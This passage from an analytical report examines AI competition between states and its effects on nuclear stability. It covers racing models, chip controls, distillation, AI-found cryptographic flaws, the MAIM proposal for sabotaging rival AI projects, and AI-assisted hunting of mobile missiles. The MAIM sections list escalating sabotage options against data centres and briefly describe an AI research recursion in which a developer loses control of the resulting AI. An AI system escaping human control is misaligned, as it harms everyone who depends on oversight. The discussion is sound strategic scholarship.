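| North Korea | Military advantage and self-reliance | No published AI strategy; Ninth Party Congress defence plan, February 2026 | Attack drones; hacking, according to outside investigators |

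## How national goals drive military competition

Most of the nine governments present their AI goals as protection against dependence, surprise or defeat. A rival may still feel threatened by a goal that the government behind it considers defensive. How strongly the rival reacts depends partly on whether the goal is to lead in AI or to adopt it, and partly on what the armed forces do with the results.

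### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection usually makes its neighbours feel less safe, because they cannot be sure how it will use the weapons. They arm too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. All of them can end up poorer and less secure even if none wanted a war. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis added that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

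Much military AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images can warn a state that its enemy is preparing to fire, or help it destroy the launchers first. A model that finds flaws in computer code can help to repair a network or to break into one. Inspecting either program would reveal little about how its owner intends to use it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to measure than planes and missiles, because tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two rivals could therefore both expect to win a war, or just as easily both fear that they are falling behind. Photographs could not settle an argument about who is ahead in AI, as they did for missiles during the Cold War. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed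 in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States was already committed to building hundreds.

### Why a primacy aim makes it worse

A state that aims to lead in AI has a harder time reassuring its rivals than one that aims only to adopt it, because many states can adopt AI at once but only one can lead. A government can show its neighbours that the AI in its hospitals is harmless, but a rival that also wants to lead would not welcome any attempt to take first place.

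How much it matters to lead in AI depends on what the leader gains. If the leader merely sells more software, other states can tolerate coming second. But some people who want the United States to race expect the leader to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every other state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this view: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it alone would bring such an advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or will be. A state that accepts all four has little reason to settle for second place, even if the leader seems friendly.

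Prestige can also make governments want to be first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the US–Soviet space race as a possible parallel, referring to a 2022 study in which Barnhart stresses how much prestige drove both governments. A government that has told its public it is winning will find it embarrassing to slow down, whatever the military value of the lead.

Rendall and colleagues think fear of a coming shift in power could be as dangerous as the present balance. A state that expects its rival to pull ahead has a reason to act while it still can, in the extreme case by attacking the rival's AI programme. The same fear can lead a state to build more weapons as insurance, long before anyone knows whether the rival's AI will work as its makers promise.

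### A two-state example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. States A and B each choose to develop AI carefully or fast.

- Going fast gives a state a benefit *b*, because it can use AI in its economy and armed forces sooner.
- Each state that goes fast also costs both states *d*, because hurried systems can fail in ways that hurt everyone, for instance by causing an accidental clash.
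- If only one state goes fast, it gains a prize *v* for being alone in front, and the other state loses *v*.

With *b* = 1 and *d* = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| Choices | Payoffs in general | No prize (*v* = 0) | Large prize (*v* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A fast, B careful | *b* + *v* − *d* and −*d* − *v* | −1 and −2 | 2 and −5 |
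| Both fast | *b* − 2*d* for each | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 |

If B is careful, going fast changes A's payoff from 0 to *b* + *v* − *d*. If B is fast, going fast changes A's payoff from −*d* − *v* to *b* − 2*d*, which is also a difference of *b* + *v* − *d*. A's best choice is therefore the same whatever B does.

Without a prize, going fast changes a state's payoff by 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so both states stay careful and get 0. With a prize of 3, the change is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so both race. Neither wins the prize, because neither is ahead of the other, and each gets −3 instead of 0. States race when the prize *v* is larger than *d* − *b*, which is 1 here.

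Game theorists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use one to set out the case for racing, but argue that it misdescribes the real choice. In their version, each side's payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone.

That disagreement is partly about the values of *b*, *d* and *v*. Supporters of racing say that early AGI would bring great benefits (a higher *b*) and that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe (a lower *d*). They also say that AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one (a higher *v*). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. If *d* were 5 instead of 2, going fast would change a state's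 payoff by 1 + 3 − 5 = −1, so both states would be careful despite the prize.

Safety research can therefore leave both states worse off. If engineers reduce *d* from 5 to 2, each hurried system becomes less dangerous, but both states start to race and their payoffs fall from 0 to −3. A mutual race would be better than mutual care only if safety work brought *d* below half of *b*. Hatz describes a more elaborate model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety similarly encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. Stafford and colleagues also found closely matched competitors especially dangerous.

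### What the example leaves out

The model's most important omission is that military adoption of AI can frighten a rival by itself. When *v* is 0, A's speed hurts B only through the shared risk of accidents. But A might use AI to track B's missiles without wanting to lead the world in AI, and B would lose as much security as if A had announced a race. India's surveillance satellites raise this problem for Pakistan, although India's stated aim is development.

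States can also race without a prize when the benefit of speed is large enough. If *b* is 3, *d* is 2 and *v* is 0, each state gains 1 by going fast, whatever the other does, but if both go fast, each ends up with −1. This resembles pollution, where each factory profits by polluting but is harmed by the others' smoke. Aiming for adoption therefore lowers the stakes but does not guarantee that states will be cautious.

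The two states in the example choose once and simultaneously, but real governments choose again every year and can respond to what they see. This makes restraint easier to sustain if each can tell whether the other is still being careful, and it also means that one state's decision to race can cause the race it feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible, partly because a state's own conduct influences its opponent.

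Governments also do not control many of the choices about AI development. American and Chinese companies set much of the pace for commercial reasons, and those within each country would compete with one another even if the other country did not exist. A government can slow them down or subsidise them, but a foreign observer may mistake an ordinary product launch for part of a national plan.

### A technology race or an arms race

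The term "arms race" usually means that rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most of its uses are not military. Many of these scholars prefer "technology race", but accept that such a race could include an arms race in military AI.

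Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to calling most of this competition a "race", because a race needs a finish line. People do not speak of a GDP race, for example, since a country that falls behind one year can catch up the next. In their view, AGI would be a finish line only if it gave its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. In 2025 they did not think the United States and China were racing to AGI, despite politicians' claims. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, but that a narrative of racing had taken hold in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

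The term "arms race" fits the military part of the competition better than the rest. Russia and Ukraine are in an arms race by any ordinary definition, because they change their drones and jammers in direct response to each other, sometimes within weeks. The case is weaker for American and Chinese military AI. The two armed forces study each other and are buying quickly, but it is hard to show that a particular Chinese purchase was a response to a particular American one. There is hardly any evidence of this kind for nuclear arsenals, and France gave other reasons for the expansion it announced in 2026.

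"Technology race, with an arms race inside it" is clumsy but probably accurate. The wording matters because a minister who believes the country is in an arms race will see a proposal for joint safety research as help for the enemy. Rival officials also hear speeches about an arms race and may plan for one.

### Inventing a technology and absorbing it

Even a country that clearly leads in AI research might gain less military power than the word "race" implies. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that armed forces gain more often from integrating a technology into training, doctrine and routines than from inventing it. Britain, for example, was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany used them to defeat France in 1940. France's tanks were at least as numerous and often better armoured, but German crews had radios and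 had practised fighting alongside aircraft and infantry.

An AI model that finds targets is of little use until a military connects it to sensors, decides who may act on its results, trains the staff and learns under what conditions it fails. Perry World House expects this to take long enough that military capabilities will keep changing for years, even if the models change every few months.

If this argument is right, a nuclear planner should worry more about which country has reorganized its military headquarters around a good model than about which has the best model. Exercises, training courses and orders for new communications equipment would be better warning signs than models' test scores. The argument also supports Horowitz and Kahn's warning against fixating on reaching AGI first.

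Militaries could become faster at absorbing AI, however. Hegseth is trying to speed this up by demanding that American forces adopt new models within 30 days, and software agents may do some of the integration work. Some capabilities also require little integration. For example, an intelligence agency that already intercepts foreign messages could use a new way of breaking codes almost at once.

### Chips, copied models and export lists

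Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that racing gives a government two priorities, to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow everyone else's. Washington's main tool for slowing others is control over chips. Hatz writes that advocates of these controls often compare advanced chips with the fissile material in a bomb, since both are physical, scarce and hard to make. The United States imposed its first broad restrictions on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened them several times since.

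The US Commerce Department's latest rule on AI chip exports dates from 16 November 2026. Before then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The rule restricts sales to such data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that the announcement came as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi.

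If export controls on chips work, they give the leader time and could let it be more cautious. They also signal to the other side that the leader means to keep it behind. China's national plans now heavily emphasise domestic chips, and every Chinese factory that succeeds will reduce the effect of later controls. A security dilemma can arise even if both sides are honest about their aims. A Chinese government that began with the modest aim of adopting AI would have reason to want more independence after 2022, and American officials could then cite its chip programme as proof of a bid for supremacy.

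Chip controls cannot stop a rival from learning from a finished model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason China was closing the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

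Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but American developers forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so much of the dispute is about contracts and scale. Distillation matters for strategic stability because it can shorten a lead. If a rival can reproduce most of a new model's abilities by asking it enough questions, being first brings less advantage and there is less reason to race. The leader may respond by keeping its best models to itself. Developers are already tightening access, monitoring use more closely and limiting large-scale queries, according to Analytics Insight. Secrecy would make the lead last longer but make it harder for rivals to judge its size.

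China has also begun to guard its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and the other 26 restricted. The banned items include the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve national defence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreigners could still use Chinese models through programming interfaces.

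Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* relayed the official explanation that the revision is routine and not directed at any country, while AsiaOne connected it with competition with Washington. Both may be right, since countries that have advanced technology normally protect it, and Chinese analysts told Global Times that China now exports technology as well as importing it. The draft resembles American policy, but Washington mainly restricts hardware that China lacks, while Beijing would restrict designs and know-how that others might want. The final list could matter more for Russia, whose developers build on Chinese models, than for the United States.

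### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

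The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates. Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. In July it publicly described how a model had helped weaken a proposed signature scheme and a reduced version of a common cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). It was probably more open then because those attacks affected no system in use.

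The United States' lead in AI mainly gave it time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been in talks since the summer. Washington therefore had months to prepare before other governments learned anything from the public statements. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, urged the operators of classified and military networks to move to the new standards faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it also told them to remove several older methods. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other offices called American leadership "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure".

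The lead may also have given Washington an opportunity to spy. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Any large intelligence agency can do the same. If only one state knew of a serious weakness, it could read some of its stored intercepts without its rival knowing which secrets had been lost. No public evidence indicates that the United States has done this, and the published descriptions do not make clear whether the weaknesses are practical to exploit. Officials in Moscow or Beijing cannot check, so a cautious planner there would have to assume that the United States has read some of their messages.

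It is not publicly known whether any nuclear command system relies on the affected mathematics. A launch order only needs to stay secret for minutes, so an enemy who decrypts it a year later learns nothing useful about that order. But warhead designs, submarine noise characteristics and the locations of hardened command posts stay sensitive for decades. Old messages about these would be the most valuable in a stored collection, and no new encryption standard can protect messages an enemy has already copied.

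According to VandeHei, the administration also asked the companies to pause work in this area, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. On 8 December, the NSA responded to similar reports by saying that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reported the agency's statement that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people. The accounts conflict over the pause but agree that theft is a danger. If it is, rapid progress in code-breaking can also strengthen a rival.

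This advantage is unlikely to last. Two American companies reached their findings separately, so a third developer could probably do the same. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) described a study that credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese data security standards, 25 of them critical. This suggests that Chinese developers have tools for the same kind of work, though they may not have matched the American discoveries, because the standards tested are experimental.

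The secret also becomes less useful against future messages as each network moves to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Armed forces will probably need longer, because some of their encryption is built into radios, satellites and missiles that engineers cannot easily reach. Poorer states with old equipment could stay exposed for years after the companies have finished, and may be unable to tell whether their own codes are affected.

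## Sabotage and preventive attack against a rival about to take the lead

A government that fears losing a race for AI can speed up its own work or try to stop its rival's. Export controls on chips are a mild form of the second approach. Some researchers think nuclear-armed states could go much further and sabotage, or even bomb, the data centres where a rival trains its best models.

### Why a state might act early

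Scholars call an attack preventive if its purpose is to stop an enemy from becoming stronger, and pre-emptive if the attacker thinks the enemy is about to strike. A state might consider preventive action against a rival's AI if it expects that AI to bring decisive military power, perhaps through new weapons or a way to disable enemy missiles. Because this would make its own nuclear deterrent much less valuable, the state would believe that its best chance of stopping the rival is now.

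Promises from the leading state would do little to prevent an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit to not using AGI for domination. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence), considers whether the United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor model that lacks that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint.

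Even a frightened state has to compare the danger with the harm that acting would bring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its leader puts the harm from being dominated at 100 and the chance of it at 50 per cent. A cyberattack would remove a fifth of the danger but bring harm of 5. A missile strike would remove three-fifths of the danger but carry a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear war that does harm of 200.

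The cyberattack reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, which outweighs its downsides. The missile strike reduces it by 30 but brings 40 in expected damage, so the leader would rule it out. If the leader becomes certain that the rival will dominate, the reductions double to 20 and 60, and the missile strike becomes the better option. Good intelligence about the rival could therefore either prevent or cause a war, depending on what it shows.

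States have attacked nuclear programmes for similar reasons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian sites in 2025. None of these targets belonged to a nuclear-armed state. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a situation in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. They believe that the leading AI powers are already in this situation and that governments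 should make it more stable.

The main concern in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A small lead could then grow too large for anyone to close. The developer could also lose control of the resulting AI, so even its allies would have reason to object.

Under MAIM, sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project. If alarmed by what it found, it could secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack data centres or their power supply with malware. The next steps would be physical strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney adds intermediate options, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or assassinating researchers. At the extreme, a nuclear explosion high above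 the United States could disable electronics across much of the country. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the severe options than the mild ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint because a government has little reason to pay for a project that its rivals will wreck before it is finished. It might instead accept slower development that others can inspect. Starting with mild sabotage also gives the target time to back down. To make restraint more likely, they want states to say in advance what they would attack, build large data centres far from cities, and agree on inspections.

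Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges that the resemblance is limited. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds. The saboteur therefore does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and its victim need not know who was responsible. The paper compares this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

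### Can a rival see the lead?

No single event marks the moment when an AI project becomes dangerous, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a developer advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Even the developer may not know how capable a model is. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that companies have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also gain abilities after its initial training, through further training or better tools. Foreign spies would have to judge a model's abilities from stolen documents and conversations.

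Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a specific activity and that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive an attack would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because a rival government might not know that AI had taken over a company's research, whereas both governments would notice a national blackout.

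This red line is becoming harder to identify. AI already does a growing share of AI research, and Rendall and colleagues think the role of coding agents in that research may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish today's AI-assisted research from full autonomy, but companies may move gradually from one to the other.

Small differences near the end of that transition could greatly change the speed of research. If AI did its part of the research almost instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast with AI doing 90 per cent of the work (1 ÷ 0.1), and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. Waiting for experiments would reduce both figures, but a spy could easily mistake a company at one of these stages for a company at the other.

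Developers also keep some of their most capable models to themselves. The cryptographic discoveries disclosed in December 2026 came from unreleased models, and the U.S. government knew about the work months before the public did. A foreign government that tested only the models on sale would have underestimated what American companies could do. Now that it knows this, it may overestimate them and suspect breakthroughs that have not happened. If developers become more secretive, spying and false alarms will probably increase.

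The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees this uncertainty as the main danger. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that a fast, transparent race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which competition tends to destroy. American developers sensibly withheld their code-breaking methods, but their decisions also show why a fast race is unlikely to be open.

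Better inspection could help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove to outsiders how the chips had been used. Inspectors would supervise the factories and test a random sample of chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips. Rivals would first have to agree on a design that none of them suspected of containing a back door, and they would have to keep track of powerful chips without the processor.

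Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept such inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to see, such as data centres in general or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be more provocative.

### Would sabotage work, and would a state dare?

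Much of the damage from sabotage might be temporary. MIRI notes that developers save copies of a model during training and can restore one made before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. A few games are weak evidence of how real governments would act, but they suggest that sabotage could become routine without ending the race.

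Wildeford and Delaney add that a company can rebuild a data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to build underground because they produce so much heat. The supply of advanced chips is also fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Protecting its projects would slow a rival's research and reveal its intentions.

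When a rival's lead is short, delaying it can be enough to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, so an attack that delayed American developers by six months could have erased their lead. But the United States would still have its researchers and its money, so China would have to keep attacking. Theft might suit China better because a stolen model would narrow the gap without destroying anything, though China would still have fewer chips to run it on.

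Protecting AI projects could also make the situation more dangerous. MAIM is relatively safe only while cheap, limited sabotage works. If companies secure their networks well enough to defeat cyberattacks, a frightened rival must choose between missiles and doing nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think MAIM would be unstable if AI projects could resist cyberattack. For anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race, Delaney lists the recommendation that the United States stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other states can see into its projects and interfere with them. Few companies would agree to that, since weaker security would also help thieves.

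The risk of nuclear retaliation is the largest obstacle to such an attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might reasonably prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. The victim could also mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one, especially if the targeted data centres also served its armed forces. The Pentagon's rush to use commercial models makes such a mistake more likely.

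Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates the danger, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal, and that agreed steps would at least make escalation more predictable. They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for risks that would exist anyway. But their reply does not make a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state credible, and a leading state that doubts the threat could ignore it and then be attacked.

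Most of this debate concerns China and the United States, but Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage, because it has little chance of catching up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### How likely is an attack?

Delaney divides the MAIM argument into three premises and gives a probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true.

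| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70 per cent |
| China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60 per cent |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60 per cent |

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. This is Delaney's estimate of the probability that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. It is not the probability of war, which would be higher if the United States refused to back down. Lowering every estimate by ten points reduces the result to 15 per cent, and raising every estimate by ten points increases it to 39 per cent. Delaney also notes that China's decision depends on how it expects Washington to react, so the premises are less independent than the multiplication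 suggests.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the factors that push states towards preventive war. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies it to three scenarios. It concludes that war is improbable, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one.

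The leading state might attack the one behind, rather than the other way around as is usually assumed. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might feel strong enough to strike, while a state without it would have to rely on a forecast. If so, the American aim of dominance could frighten China for a further reason, since Chinese planners would have to consider both what the United States might do with superintelligence and what it might do to stop China from building its own.

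Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that states will attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But governments risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could lead them to do so again. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

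The argument that leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction has weakened since Trump began talking about "super intelligence" and a leading Chinese Communist Party journal warned of an intelligence explosion. Leaders who use these words may not act on them, but their intelligence agencies now have good reason to investigate.

### The case that no lead would be decisive

The political scientist James Fearon rejects the premise behind the argument. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he contends that AGI will not let its owner safely conquer a nuclear-armed state whose forces are well arranged for retaliation. Nuclear weapons matter because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous.

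To escape this danger, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks a disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no realistic way to test them together. For example, if an attack had 2,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them would work would be about 14 per cent. Backup systems would improve the odds, but no leader could be sure by how much. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country.

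Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and better AI does not change how much each side cares. A state with a secure second-strike force therefore has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres and would do better to spend the money on protecting its own weapons.

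This is a strong argument against expecting sudden world domination. It is less reassuring for a state with a small or exposed arsenal, and Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing forces enough to start a costly and dangerous arms race. He also thinks the first states to exploit AI in battle might seize or defend marginal territory, though he guesses that AI would favour defenders once more than one state had it.

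Leaders may also act on mistaken beliefs. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do. Brundage warns that a government may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and sees more danger in an intense crisis where each side fears the other is about to attack.

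### No known government policy of sabotage

No government is known to have adopted a policy of threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Neither the United States nor China has publicly said it would attack a foreign data centre to stop a rival from training a model. In 2025 MIRI asked why states were not already making such threats or going beyond export controls if the logic was so compelling.

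Governments may not believe a decisive lead is coming, or they may be preparing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need no special policy to spy on a rival's technology and plan how to disrupt it, because that is already their job. Secret preparations could make sabotage possible, but they would not produce the restraint MAIM is meant to create, because a state cannot be deterred by a threat it does not know about.

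Some researchers propose alternatives to threatening sabotage or attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay responding to MAIM, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who leads or how fast the technology advances. These preparations would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, but a rival might see some of them as an attempt to escape its deterrent.

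Experts on AI security are also more interested in preventing sabotage than in threatening it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do, with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists. It puts a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance, meaning a policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging a country's own AI. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Governments that follow this advice will be trying to remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

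## Whether AI can expose submarines and mobile missiles

A lead in AI would let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival only if it also took away the rival's ability to retaliate. The hardest weapons to destroy are missile submarines and mobile launchers, the trucks that carry land-based missiles, because they move and hide. AI is good at finding faint patterns in images and sound, so it could help locate both. Most of the evidence suggests that submarines in the open ocean will stay hidden for decades. Mobile launchers are more exposed, though destroying all of them at once would still be very hard. States may still change their forces because they cannot be sure their weapons would survive an attack.

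### The steps of a disarming strike

An attacker would have to complete six steps against every weapon that could hit back, at almost the same moment.

| Step | What AI could improve | What AI cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a possible weapon | Sorting far more images, radar returns and sound recordings than human analysts can | Sound from a quiet submarine fades into the noise of the sea |
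| Identify it | Telling a launcher from an ordinary truck, using earlier pictures | A satellite sees nothing of a launcher in a tunnel |
| Track it | Predicting its route and handing it from one sensor to the next | The number of sensors within range, and the energy they need |
| Pass on the location | Choosing the best weapon and sending it the coordinates quickly | Most radio waves barely penetrate seawater |
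| Strike | Correcting the aim in flight, if the weapon can receive updates | The weapon's flight time |
| Confirm | Comparing images from before and after | The few minutes left for a second attempt before survivors fire |

An attacker needs to do little searching when the targets are silos. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy had made silos vulnerable. In their summary for the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The improvement came from better missile guidance and navigation, not AI. Lieber and Press think a plausible strike could now eliminate 200 silos. But at 90 per cent per warhead, if the attacker aimed two warheads at each silo and the warheads failed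 independently, an average of two silos would survive.

### How close to perfect an attack must be

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and that each attempt is independent. Ten launchers survive on average, and the chance that the attacker destroys all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each launcher.

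A launcher can also move while the attacker's missile is in flight. At 40 km/h, it can travel 20 kilometres in 30 minutes, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. It could then be anywhere in a circle of roughly 1,250 square kilometres (π × 20²), though mountains and a lack of roads would reduce the area. If one warhead wrecked any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker would need about 45 warheads to cover the circle.

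AI could shorten only part of that half hour. Suppose analysts take five minutes to identify the launcher and pass on its position, and the missile takes the other 25 to arrive. Software that did the analysts' work instantly would reduce the area the launcher could reach to about 870 square kilometres. A faster weapon would reduce it much more. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time the launcher could reach an area of only about 140 square kilometres.

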